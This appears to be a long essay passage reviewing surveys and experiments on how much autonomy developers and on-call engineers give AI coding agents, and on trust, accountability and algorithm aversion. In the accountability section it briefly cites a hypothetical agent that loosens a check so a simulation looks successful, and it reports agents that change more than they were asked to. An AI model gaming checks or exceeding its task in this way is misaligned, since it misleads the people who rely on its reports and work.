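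The sponsors also have something to sell. Yaron invests in companies that serve AI engineers, and ran the survey with Notion and Vercel, two software companies that sell AI products. A finding that everyone else is already using agents is good advertising for them. Grafana can profit from both enthusiasm and doubt, because it sells AI features and tools for monitoring AI. One of its executives called explainability "the price of admission" for autonomy. Stack Overflow licenses answers written by people as a way to make AI more trustworthy, and 93% of respondents to its survey considered it important for AI to cite its sources.

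There is no sign that any of these organisations invented or altered answers. A sponsor's influence is easier to see in which questions it asks, which answers it adds together and what headline it chooses. Grafana, for example, presented the same responses as "77% support" for autonomous action in its press release and under the heading "The trust gap" in its own article. The safest course is to ignore the headline and look for the exact question, the answer options and the number of people who answered.

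### What teams do with their agents

Researchers can also study caution by looking at how teams set up the agents they already use. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners and carried out 20 interview-based case studies across 26 fields. They found that 68% of agents take at most ten steps before a person has to intervene, and 74% depend mainly on people to evaluate their output. Practitioners named reliability as their greatest difficulty because they struggled to ensure and measure the correctness of an agent's work.

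These teams limited the agents' autonomy in the design of the system, so the caution didn't depend on an engineer deciding each time how much to allow. A limit on steps makes sense if errors compound. If each step has a 2% chance of going wrong and the agent never corrects itself, it would complete ten steps without a mistake about 82% of the time, but fifty steps only about 36% of the time. A short run also leaves the person less to check.

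Still, a ten-step limit is a poor measure of how much harm an agent can do, since the agent could delete a database in its first step. A team may also choose short runs because they are cheaper and faster, or because the job needs no more than ten steps. The study dates from 2025, and agents that correct their own mistakes can now work for much longer. Its figures are better evidence that builders deliberately kept agents simple than that they feared them.

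In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code. Unfamiliarity can't explain the figure, because the staff know the models well and have strong reasons to use them. But steering and contributing are different from approving. An engineer who tells an agent what to build, or finishes a job the agent could not, is making up for something the agent lacks. The 88% may therefore reflect the models' current limits more than engineers' reluctance to let them act alone.

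Engineers can also be less cautious in practice than they say they are. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 agent-written pull requests that were merged into established GitHub projects in May and early June 2026. GitHub showed no human reviewer for 44.3% of them. The share with a human reviewer varied by agent, from 33.3% for Claude Code to 87.5% for Cursor. Half of the Claude Code pull requests were merged within 25 minutes.

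A change with no recorded reviewer may still have been checked. The developer who gave the agent the task may have read the code on their own machine before accepting it, which GitHub would not record. The sample is also small and includes only changes that somebody accepted. Even so, probably not all of those changes got the careful check that developers describe when explaining what makes them trust AI. Some people who say they supervise agents may do so only lightly.

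### Telling reluctance from other reasons

Suppose four engineers say they never let an agent act unsupervised. The first would like to, but the company forbids it. The second tried it, and the agent kept failing. The third works on a system that gives agents no way to make changes. The fourth has a capable agent and permission to use it, but still wants to trigger each action personally. Only the fourth is reluctant in the sense that matters here. A survey that records only their shared answer can't distinguish the fourth engineer from the others.

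Grafana's comparison comes closest to isolating reluctance, because the same people judged analysis and action on the same scale. A sample full of AI enthusiasts would probably understate distrust of both, but would be less likely to create the difference between them. That difference is modest, at 15% against 4% to 5%, but it is good evidence that some engineers object specifically to letting AI act. Most of Grafana's respondents had no objection to autonomous action in principle, and the much larger majorities who supervise their agents must include many people with the other three engineers' reasons.

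These surveys leave out the information needed to judge whether any of this caution is justified. Engineers who say they block unapproved changes don't also report how often their agent is wrong, how many of its mistakes they catch, or how much harm a ten-minute delay does. An engineer who insists on approving a spelling correction gives the same answer as one who insists on approving the deletion of a customer database. To tell them apart, researchers have to ask about particular tasks and actions, as Choudhuri and colleagues and Wu and colleagues did with developers.

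## Where developers draw the line, and why

Developers may hold back because the agent could be wrong. They may also hold back because they feel accountable for the work or enjoy it too much to give it away. Two surveys from 2026 help separate these reasons. Choudhuri and colleagues asked how much autonomy developers would accept in an AI, and Wu and colleagues asked how much developers already give their agents.

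### What developers at Microsoft would accept

Choudhuri and colleagues emailed 8,000 Microsoft developers in different roles, teams and regions, and 1,193 replied. Removing incomplete, careless and uninformative replies left 448 people. Each had picked two or three kinds of work and explained in their own words where they wanted AI to play the biggest role in each over the next one to three years, what they did not want it to handle, and why.

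The researchers combined the two answers to determine the most AI involvement each developer would accept. For example, a developer who wanted AI to write tests but insisted on checking them before use would accept, at most, AI that does the work and waits for approval. Three language models from different companies placed 1,535 such answers on the five-level scale from no AI to full automation, with each label decided by majority vote. Two researchers labelled a sample of 67 people's answers by hand, and their labels closely matched the models'.

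In the median answer, the developer would let AI produce the work but would have to approve it before it took effect. In 74% of answers, developers allowed AI that much autonomy or less. In another 10%, they would let AI go ahead unless they vetoed it, and in 16% they accepted full automation. So developers would let AI do the work in at least half of the answers, but would let it act without their approval in only about a quarter.

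The kind of work made a difference, which the researchers express as an odds ratio. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 26% chance gives odds of 26 to 74, or about 0.35. An odds ratio is one set of odds divided by another. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means the thing is less likely. An odds ratio of 0.5 would lower those odds to about 0.18 and the chance from 26% to 15%, a drop of somewhat less than half.

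Developers' odds of accepting more autonomy were 0.42 times as high for design and planning as for development work such as coding and fixing bugs, and 0.33 times as high for a group of tasks that included mentoring, learning and communication. "Relationships are important," wrote one developer who didn't want AI to mentor anyone. Another worried about planning because "misalignment here can derail entire projects". The odds were 1.67 times as high for testing, code review and security as for development, perhaps because checking is already part of that work.

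Infrastructure and operations, the category closest to the on-call engineer's job, did not differ clearly from development. But the operations category covered tasks such as setting up environments, monitoring and customer support, and had no separate entry for repairing a live system during an incident.

### Accountability, identity and effort

The developers also rated each task on how important it was, how much they identified with it, how accountable they felt for it and how much mental effort it took. The researchers calculated how each rating related to the odds of crossing the action boundary, where AI starts doing the work, and the decision boundary, where sign-off becomes optional. The table shows the odds ratio for a rise of one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) in each rating. The brackets give the range of values that fit the data reasonably well.

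| A higher rating for | Odds of letting AI act | Odds of letting AI decide |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 0.82 (0.70–0.98) | 0.91 (0.76–1.09) |
| Identification with the task | 0.89 (0.74–1.07) | 0.78 (0.64–0.95) |
| Mental effort | 0.97 (0.83–1.14) | 1.20 (1.05–1.42) |
| Experience with AI | 1.27 (1.00–1.61) | 1.29 (1.01–1.65) |
| Tolerance for risk | 1.40 (1.00–1.96) | 1.46 (1.03–2.07) |

Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI do it, even when they welcomed suggestions. One said of code review that approving a change "puts my name on it and makes me partially responsible for it". Those who identified with a task were less willing to let AI decide. Demanding tasks had the opposite effect, and one developer who accepted full automation explained that there was "simply too much work to do". (That comment is about the amount of work, though, while the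 rating was about mental effort.)

These effects are modest. If 26% of developers would let AI decide, an odds ratio of 0.78 would lower that share to about 22%, and a ratio of 1.20 would raise it to about 30%. If 60% would let AI act, the odds ratio of 0.82 for accountability would lower that share to about 55%.

Choudhuri and colleagues conclude that accountability governs whether AI may act, while identity and effort govern whether it may decide. The data don't support such a sharp division. The ranges for accountability at the two boundaries overlap almost entirely, and those for identification overlap almost as much. An effect that is statistically clear at one boundary and unclear at the other may still be equally strong at both. The safer reading is that accountability and identification both make developers somewhat more reluctant to grant autonomy.

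The importance of a task made no clear difference at either boundary. This is surprising, because if developers were weighing the effort of approval against the harm from a mistake, they should be more cautious about important work. However, the study's definition of importance included a task's value to the developer's own goals and the benefit of finishing it sooner, so it is a poor measure of how much harm a mistake would do.

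Developers with more AI experience and a greater tolerance for risk were more willing to let AI decide. A developer at the bottom of the risk scale wanted to be personally confident that technical work was correct and wrote, "I don't usually get that confidence when leaning heavily on [AI]". Neither years of building software nor enthusiasm for new technology made a clear difference. Because the survey was taken at one time, it can't show whether using AI taught some developers that it is dependable or whether people who already trusted AI used it more.

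All the respondents worked at one company that strongly promotes AI. The researchers removed 412 people who had written nothing substantial, almost as many as they kept, and people with strong opinions probably wrote more. Some labels are also debatable. One developer counted under full automation had written that implementation "shouldn't require too much oversight", which allows for some oversight. The close agreement between people and models shows that they applied the categories consistently, but a short written answer may misrepresent what a developer would accept.

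### What users of coding agents allow

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 people who were using coding agents in August and September 2026. Respondents rated how much autonomy they gave an agent in each of 11 activities, from 1 for close supervision to 5 for independent work. About half gave a 4 or 5 to testing (53%) and documentation (51%), compared with 39% for security and compliance and 34% for planning. But ratings varied widely for every activity. For example, 12% supervised the agent closely in testing, and 13% let it work independently in planning.

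The researchers found that differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variance in the ratings, a measure of how widely the ratings spread around their average. Differences between activities explained only 2.1%, so knowing who gave a rating would help much more in predicting it than knowing which activity it was for.

The other 70.3% includes measurement error and each developer's own pattern across activities. Suppose one developer gives an agent freedom in testing and supervises it in documentation, while another does the reverse. The activity matters to both, but testing and documentation have the same average, so none of this variation counts towards the 2.1%. Developers therefore don't agree on which activities are suitable, but these figures don't show how much the activity matters to each of them.

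The survey also asked how often people approved seven types of agent action without looking closely. The share who often did so ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Among people who reviewed code carefully, 61% often approved at least one type of action this way, compared with 67% of everyone else, which is not a clear difference. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to look less closely when an agent asked for permission, and they did not compensate with more safeguards.

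Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, which mattered because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. Wu and colleagues suggest that some developers may focus less on approving actions and more on watching the agent so they can interrupt it. People who know more about security may also recognise harmless requests more quickly. There is little evidence yet for either explanation, and the group that had not heard of any incidents included only 46 people.

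Developers most often intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), taken a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked it to (51%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command as a reason.

The survey then asked what would make developers willing to give agents more autonomy. The researchers sorted 175 written answers into four groups, and an answer could belong to more than one:

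| The agent should be | Share | In one developer's words |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 66% | "It understands my codebase, not just code" |
| Observable, so that people can see what it does and why | 35% | "a persistent, reviewable action log" |
| Bounded by permissions and other limits | 34% | "I want to decide exactly what the agent can access" |
| Reversible | 19% | "every change could be cleanly reverted when something goes wrong" |

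A more reliable agent makes fewer mistakes. The other three qualities help people notice mistakes, prevent the worst ones or repair the damage, so they would be useful even if the agent were wrong just as often. Developers asked for at least one of these three in 59% of answers. These requests were more common in answers about autonomy than in answers to a general question about what people would fix or add. Among the 90 developers who answered both questions, 32% asked for limits in response to the autonomy question and 12% in response to the general one. Reliability came up about equally often in both. Better models alone would therefore probably not satisfy many of these developers.

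The percentages reflect what developers thought to mention, so one who didn't mention reversibility may still want it. The sample is also fairly unusual. Participants volunteered, mostly through social media and referrals, and could receive $6. The researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions, removing 251 because they were finished in under 13 minutes when the survey was designed to take 20 to 30. This probably excluded many bots and careless answers, but perhaps also some fast readers. The survey also didn't ask about settings that approve certain actions automatically. Approving a familiar, harmless command at a glance may be sensible.

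### Does the task or the person matter more?

The two studies' findings seem to conflict. Choudhuri and colleagues found large differences between kinds of work, whereas Wu and colleagues found that the activity explained almost nothing. Wu and colleagues suggest that developers may consider a task's risks when they say how much autonomy they would accept, but go by habit or convenience when they actually use an agent. Many agents also let people set permissions for a whole session or project, which makes it harder to treat each activity differently.

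This is plausible, but the results are closer than they look. In the Microsoft data, the measured features of tasks and developers together explained about 7% of the variation in accepted autonomy. When the statistical model also allowed each developer to have a general level of their own, the figure rose to 49%. People differed far more than tasks did in what they would accept as well as in what they granted. (Some of this may only reflect how people answer surveys, since a person who picks high numbers or writes sweeping statements tends to do so throughout.)

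The choice of tasks probably explains much of the remaining difference. Choudhuri and colleagues included mentoring and communication with clients, which many people would want to keep however good AI becomes. Wu and colleagues asked only about activities in which people use coding agents. The categories also hide some disagreements. The Microsoft study puts testing and security in the same high-autonomy group, but respondents in Wu's survey gave testing the most autonomy and security nearly the least.

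Developers agree much more about particular actions than about activities. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 people who use agents, then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Ninety-eight percent were more willing to grant permission if the agent could only read, but 69% were less willing to let it delete files, and 56% would never give it root access (control over the whole machine). One interviewee said they would be "very, very extremely careful" about changes to system settings and would probably make them themselves.

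Testing can involve reading a file, running a harmless program or wiping a database. An average for testing therefore combines actions that nearly everyone would allow with some that most people would refuse. An engineer who gives an agent freedom in testing but won't let it delete anything is being consistent. People may still be less strict in practice than they say they are. In Salerno's survey, 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, but in Wu's survey, about one person in five often let an agent read sensitive files without looking closely.

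### Developers at work

For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), Huang, Reyna and colleagues watched 13 experienced developers use agents on tasks they had chosen, and surveyed 99 others. ("Vibe coding" means accepting an agent's code without checking it.) Nine of the 13 reviewed every change. Two developers had plans of about 70 steps, but neither let the agent carry out more than six at a time.

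The 99 people Huang and colleagues surveyed between August and October 2025 were active in AI projects on GitHub, so they probably liked agents more than most developers do. Even so, none of them described agents as suitable for completely autonomous work. For deployment and infrastructure, eight people thought agents unsuitable and three thought them suitable. For high-stakes or privacy-sensitive work, eight thought them unsuitable and none thought them suitable. Agents have since improved so much that some of the judgments about difficult tasks are probably out of date. By the time of Wu's survey, some developers let agents work independently, even in planning.

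Three of the developers Huang and colleagues observed were working outside their expertise. They let the agent lead and did not necessarily read its code, but they watched its decisions and tested the results. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu found something similar when they interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them from one technology company, for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). One said that with an unfamiliar software library, "I usually will have to trust the model". Another had reviewed every line of a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, thought the lines "looked legit", and released it.

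People sometimes give an agent more freedom because they can't judge its work, when it would be safer to give it less. This makes autonomy a poor measure of trust. Deadlines can have the same effect. A developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues described having three hours to deliver something and said, "I'm not going to read anything". This fits the Microsoft finding that demanding work makes people more willing to let AI decide, though the developer's reason was time pressure rather than a better agent.

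Other developers match their scrutiny to the consequences. One of Dhanorkar's interviewees was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demonstration that nobody would depend on. Another read and approved every line of code that went into a larger system, because colleagues would make decisions in meetings that relied on the developer knowing exactly how it worked. That developer read the code to understand it as well as to catch mistakes, and would still need to understand it even if the agent made none.

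Researchers don't seem to have published comparable interviews with on-call engineers about why they allow or refuse an agent's repairs. There is more evidence about the agents themselves. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on large online systems, describes one agent that helped with more than 3,000 incidents in a year, shortened the search for root causes by about a quarter and had a satisfaction score of 95%. But every such report on an agent in production came from the company that built it, and a high satisfaction score doesn't show whether engineers would let the agent act alone.

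It is hard to predict what on-call engineers would say from what developers say. On-call engineers may feel more accountable than developers because a bad repair harms customers immediately, which would make them more cautious. But they also work under heavy pressure at inconvenient hours, which seems to make people delegate more.

### Work that people want to keep

Some developers keep a task because they identify with it, not because they doubt the agent. A developer in the Microsoft study didn't want to hand a design to AI and have it write all the code "because I enjoy coding". Better evidence that the agent is reliable would not address that reason. In Wu's survey, 51% said they chose to work without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill.

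Professional pride can also make people careful. Engineers interviewed for *Understanding the Building Blocks of Accountability in Software Engineering* (2024) mentioned their own integrity and meeting their colleagues' expectations. AI may weaken the second motive. *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) compares feedback from colleagues with feedback from language models and describes decisions about the models' feedback as more solitary. The models' feedback is less socially and emotionally demanding, but developers have to hold themselves to the standard that their colleagues used to help enforce.

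Wanting to keep enjoyable work is reasonable, but it is not evidence that an agent would do the work badly. When a shop's checkout breaks, customers don't benefit from an engineer's preference for repairing it by hand. Choudhuri and colleagues also warn against building a professional identity on whatever AI cannot do yet, since each new model can do some of those things. They recommend basing that identity on good judgment instead.

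That advice is difficult to follow in practice because people develop judgment by doing the work, including the simple tasks that are easiest to hand over. If junior engineers never diagnose an ordinary fault, they may be unable to recognise a bad diagnosis later. This is a good reason to keep some of the work for people, but more so during quiet periods than during an outage at 3 a.m. Identity may also matter less in operations, because few engineers are likely to count late-night rollbacks among the work they love.

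### Must the person who answers for a result control it?

Accountability gives engineers a more general argument for keeping the final step. It can be set out like this:

1. If an action goes wrong, somebody has to answer for it.
2. An agent cannot answer for it, so a person must.
3. It is unfair to make people answer for something they could not control.
4. To control an agent's action, a person has to check and approve it beforehand.
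5. So a person should approve each of the agent's actions.

Most engineers would agree that somebody has to answer for an outage. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) explains why this can't be the agent, with the example of a scientist who loosens a check to make a simulation look successful. The scientist knows, when deciding what to do, that their institution can respond. If an agent loosens the check, people can investigate and change how they use the agent, but that prospect did not restrain it when it chose the action. Developers surveyed for *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) expected people to keep reviewing AI-generated code partly for accountability, and some mentioned legal liability.

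That still leaves open which person should be held responsible. Camargo (2026), in *It Is Not My Code Anymore*, imagines a language model that writes code that divides by zero. A developer glances at the change and approves it, the program fails, and a student can't enrol in a course. The developer was careless, but Camargo argues that we must also examine the release process, the software around the model and the organisation that runs the service.

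The demand for fairness is the strongest part of the argument. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adopts the principle that responsibility should match a person's ability and authority to control the outcome. After an incident, organisations often blame whoever approved the action or happened to be on call. That blame may be "administratively clear while remaining causally false".

Elish (2019) named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person absorbs the blame for a failure caused by an automated system they had little control over. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) gives the example of airline pilots. Software flies a modern aircraft most of the time, but American regulations make the pilots responsible for its operation throughout, even if they had only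 partial control when something went wrong.

An approval prompt can put an engineer in the same position. At 3 a.m., the engineer on call may have one minute to decide, based on a summary the agent wrote. Pressing "approve" shifts the blame to the engineer without giving them much control. In Wu's survey, 46% worried about having to answer for code that they did not fully understand or that no longer felt like theirs, and 50% admitted that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Engineers who fear blame therefore have good reason to refuse responsibility for actions they can't check, but little reason to ask for an approval button.

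The claim that control requires approving each action is the weakest step in the argument. The shop's engineers would answer for their 5% rule even though nobody approves the rollbacks it triggers. They control it by choosing the condition, testing the rule and keeping the ability to switch it off. One developer in Dhanorkar's study would treat AI-generated code similarly. People would be "100% responsible for test cases", and nobody would need to read the code if the tests captured everything the designers wanted. Choudhuri and colleagues similarly propose that developers should answer for how they reviewed the work as well as how it turned out.

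Tests rarely capture everything that designers want. Engineers can also take responsibility for a colleague's unchecked work more easily than for an agent's, because the colleague has a reputation to protect and can be expected to take care. Limits on what an agent can do have to replace some of that assurance.

The reply therefore works best when people have agreed in advance what the agent may do. An engineer could reasonably take responsibility for letting an agent restore the previous version within fifteen minutes of a release, after testing that rollback and confirming that it is safe for existing orders. Letting the agent do whatever gets payments working again would be harder to justify, because it might delete data or change a security setting that nobody had considered. In both cases, accountability gives engineers a claim to set the agent's limits. It justifies requiring their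 approval for each action only when those limits are too loose and the engineers have the time and knowledge to judge what the agent proposes.

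## Trust, reliance and calibration

To set sensible limits for an agent, engineers have to judge how well it does each task they might allow. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the agent will serve their goals even though the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is behavior, such as accepting the agent's diagnosis or letting it run a rollback. Trustworthiness is how well the agent actually performs, regardless of what anyone believes.

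*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on how people use automated systems, from autopilots to the controls of paper mills. Earlier researchers had called trust a belief, an intention or the act of relying on someone. Lee and See arranged these in a sequence in which beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes intention, and intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. Trust matters most when a system is too complex for people to understand fully, as an agent usually is.

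### Reliance without trust, and trust without reliance

An engineer can rely on an agent without trusting it, for example under a deadline. At the shop, the engineer on call might approve a rollback proposed by an agent they consider mediocre, because the shop is losing money and they have no better idea.

Engineers may also trust an agent without relying on it. An engineer may be sure that the agent would roll back the payment system correctly but still do it by hand because company rules keep agents away from that system. Lee and See mention operators who trust a system and mean to use it but don't have time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it's worth. Self-confidence also affects reliance, so an engineer who wrote the payment code may work without an agent that a newcomer would use, even if both trust it equally.

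A company that counts how often its engineers accept an agent's proposals is therefore measuring reliance, not trust.

Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), call relying too much on automation *misuse* and relying too little on it *disuse*. Lee and See give examples of both. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. At the shop, letting an agent change the customer database would be misuse if it often gets such changes wrong, while waking an engineer for a rollback that the agent almost never gets wrong would be disuse.

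### What trust rests on

According to Lee and See, people base their trust in automation on three kinds of information. Performance is what the system does, including how reliable it has been. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended.

Engineers can judge a fixed rule almost entirely by its process, because they can read the rule. An agent's process is harder to judge. The agent can show its evidence and reasoning, as almost all of Grafana's respondents wanted, but that explanation is another output that could be wrong. Purpose is easy to overlook. If a company assigned the repair of a live database to an agent designed to edit code on a developer's machine, the agent's good record with code would be a poor guide to how well it would do the repair.

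Trust that rests on only one of these is fragile. Suppose an engineer trusts an agent only because its last thirty diagnoses were right. When it gets one wrong, the engineer cannot tell whether the failure was a fluke or the first of many. But an engineer who knows that the agent was misled by logs that arrived late can distrust it when logs are late and keep trusting it otherwise.

Trust also falls when the kinds of information conflict. Lee and See cite research showing that managers lose a lot of trust if their actions contradict their stated intentions. By analogy, an agent whose developers described it as read-only might lose more trust by harmlessly changing a setting than by misdiagnosing a fault.

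### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's trustworthiness. An engineer who expects an agent to be right 90% of the time is well calibrated if the agent is right that often. Lee and See add two measures, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much trust changes with the system's performance. It is poor if an agent's accuracy ranges from 60% to 99% and the engineer's trust hardly changes. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. An engineer with high specificity trusts an agent's rollbacks and its database changes to different degrees, and trusts both less when half the logs are missing.

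Suppose an agent makes 100 recommendations and 90 of them are right. Two engineers each accept 90. One chooses which to accept at random, and the other checks them well:

| | Accepts at random | Checks well |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 81 | 88 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 9 | 2 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 9 | 2 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 1 | 8 |

Two engineers may each accept 90% of the recommendations of an agent that is right 90% of the time, even if only one of them checks well enough to tell good recommendations from bad. A manager who compared only their acceptance rates with the agent's accuracy would conclude that both are well calibrated.

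Suppose every recommendation carries the same costs as the checkout rollback, which were $200,000 for a wrong action, $30,000 for rejecting a right one and $5,050 for the review and delay. An engineer who checks well catches 80% of the errors, and the review is worth about $10,350 per recommendation after its costs. An engineer who accepts at random catches 10% of the errors but also rejects 10% of the right recommendations. That review loses $5,750 per recommendation, so the shop would do better to let the agent act alone.

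An acceptance rate is therefore a poor measure of whether an engineer's caution is useful. To find out, a company would have to record which recommendations the engineer rejected and later check whether those recommendations were wrong.

### How trust changes after a mistake

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with 2,367 people in total. In the first, participants acted as admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done. One group first saw 15 predictions by a statistical model along with the true results, a second made 15 predictions themselves and learned how accurate they were, and a third did both. A fourth group skipped this step. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine a cash bonus.

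The model did better than people in all five experiments. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's when they predicted students' success, and 90% to 97% larger when they ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. The 741 people who saw both the model's results and a person's were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 610 of them had seen it do better.

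In the first experiment, people who had seen no results rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5 on average, while those who had seen only the model's results rated it at 2.49. Average confidence in their own predictions was 2.70 among people who had seen no results and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers called this reluctance to rely on the model "algorithm aversion" and concluded that people lose confidence in a model more quickly than in a person who makes the same mistake.

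Part of the lost confidence was a sensible correction. In the largest experiment, people who had seen no results expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, while those who had seen both sets of results expected about 16. The true number was about six. But seeing the results made estimates of the model's average error less accurate. People who had seen no results guessed 5.1 places and those who had seen both sets guessed 6.5, when the true figure was about 4.4. The people who had seen both sets still expected their own error to be larger than the model's, at 8.3 places, so many of them seem to have turned down a model they believed was better.

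The effect was limited. Among people in that experiment who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 55% of those who had seen its results chose the model, compared with 63% of those who had not.

Explaining why an automated system might make mistakes can increase people's trust in it. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) report three studies of university students using an automated aid. The students initially trusted the aid, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable one unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation also increased trust and reliance when the aid did not deserve them. A plausible account of an agent's failures could therefore reassure engineers without helping them predict the next failure.

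### A small amount of control

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst and colleagues tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could change its answers. They asked 288 people to predict high school students' percentile scores on a maths test, and told everyone that the model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to choose between the model's unchanged predictions and their own, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% when they could adjust each of its predictions by up to 10 percentiles.

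In another experiment, with 816 people, participants were more likely to choose a model if they could adjust its predictions, but how much they could adjust them hardly mattered. Only 47% chose a model they couldn't change, compared with 71% when they could adjust its predictions by up to 10 percentiles, 71% for up to 5, and 68% for up to 2. Those allowed 10 percentiles moved the predictions by only 5 on average.

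Letting participants adjust the model slightly led more of them to rely on it. This helped them because the model was better than they were and their adjustments did little damage. With a poor model, the same freedom would presumably have harmed them by increasing their reliance on it. An approval button could similarly make engineers comfortable with an agent while doing little to prevent its mistakes, particularly if they approve its actions without looking closely.

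Greater control can also be harmful. Some participants in the airline task could overrule 10 of the model's 20 predictions by any amount. Of these participants, 77% chose to use the model, but the group did no better than those who had to take the model as it was or leave it. An engineer with an approval prompt has this stronger kind of control, since rejecting a repair overrules the agent completely. The participants had no more information than the model, apart from the names of the states. Engineers often know things that their agents don't, so their interventions may be better, but the experiment is a reason to check whether they are.

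### Advice and decisions

People were reluctant to use algorithms in some experiments and eager in others. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people gave more weight to advice they believed came from an algorithm than to the same kind of advice from people. Experienced professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which reduced their accuracy.

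*We and It* (Chugunova and Sele, 2020) reviews 118 experiments on how people interact with machines and suggests that the results depend partly on who has the final say. People often welcome a machine's advice, sometimes too readily, but resist giving up the decision altogether. In one study it describes, people choosing who should make a moral decision most often chose a doctor advised by a computer system, over a doctor or the system alone. In another, resistance to medical AI disappeared when the researchers presented it as supporting a doctor instead of replacing one.

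Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl (2020) reviewed 84 experiments in *Why Are We Averse Towards Algorithms?* and listed an algorithm's agency among the factors that affect whether people avoid it. In their 2024 review of algorithm aversion and appreciation, they report that people reject algorithms' decisions more often than human decisions, although many prefer algorithmic advice to human advice.

This looks like the engineers' attitude, but the evidence is weaker than the number of experiments suggests. Chugunova and Sele say their explanation rests on relatively few studies. Experiments that find aversion also tend to make people choose between a human and a machine, while experiments on advice let them combine the two, so people may simply dislike having to give one up.

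People do not always object to algorithms making decisions. Chugunova and Sele describe warehouse workers who thought an algorithm handed out their tasks more fairly than human managers did, and people in a laboratory who were more satisfied when a robot had more freedom to schedule the team's work. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025) reports three experiments in which 841 people chose between human and algorithmic decision-makers for financial or romantic matters. The experiments showed little sign of a general aversion to algorithms. People weighed the control they would lose against the benefits, and the balance depended on the context.

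Most of these experiments concern who makes the final decision on a prediction, and the algorithm doesn't take actions such as restarting a server or deleting a file. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, points out that most research on trust covers systems that recommend or inform. When an agent sends an email or changes a file, its user has to judge both whether the result is right and whether the agent should have acted at all.

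Researchers have begun to test this second judgment. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) describes an experiment with an agent that could send messages for its user in a group discussion. The researchers varied whether the agent asked the user first always, only when it detected sensitive information, or never. They also varied how much of the user's personal information it could see. How this access affected trust depended on the agent's autonomy, so measuring trust in an autonomous agent without considering what information it can see would be misleading.

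*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) illustrates a similar choice with a language-learning assistant. The assistant can propose a practice session and wait for approval, or add the session to the user's calendar and report afterwards. In the paper's experiment with people, a single intervention that was wrong for the situation sharply reduced trust. Language models used as judges penalized agents less than people did for doing too much or too little, so developers who test agents with them may underestimate how strongly users will react.

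None of these experiments involved engineers repairing live systems. They make it plausible that people apply a stricter standard to an agent that acts, but they don't show how much stricter an on-call engineer's standard is, or whether it is too strict.

### Is the hesitation irrational?

Jussupow and colleagues define algorithm aversion as a biased assessment. By that definition, an engineer who withholds permission because the agent really does make too many serious mistakes isn't averse to it. Some people who favour automation might still call engineers' hesitation algorithm aversion and treat it as a bias to overcome.

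Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, distinguishes two reasons people avoid an algorithm. They may believe it performs worse, or they may dislike choosing it regardless of how well it performs. Better evidence can change the belief but not the dislike. Participants in Antoniou's experiment judged answers to economic questions and showed no sign of favouring those written by people.

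The participants in Dietvorst's experiments had good reason to choose the model, because they could compare its results with their own on the same task and a bad prediction could cost them only part of a small bonus. An engineer usually hasn't seen the agent and a colleague handle many of the same incidents. One wrong command can also do more damage than many right ones prevent, so an engineer might reasonably refuse to let an agent act even if it makes fewer mistakes than people do.

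Engineers can rationally react more strongly to an agent's mistake than to a colleague's. Suppose an engineer thinks a new agent is equally likely to have an error rate of 1% or 10%, for an average of 5.5%. If its first repair is wrong, the 10% rate becomes ten times as likely as the 1% rate, and the engineer should now expect errors about 9.2% of the time. The same mistake by a colleague whose long record shows a 5.5% error rate should hardly change the engineer's estimate. If many teams use the same agent, the fault that caused one bad repair may also affect all of them.

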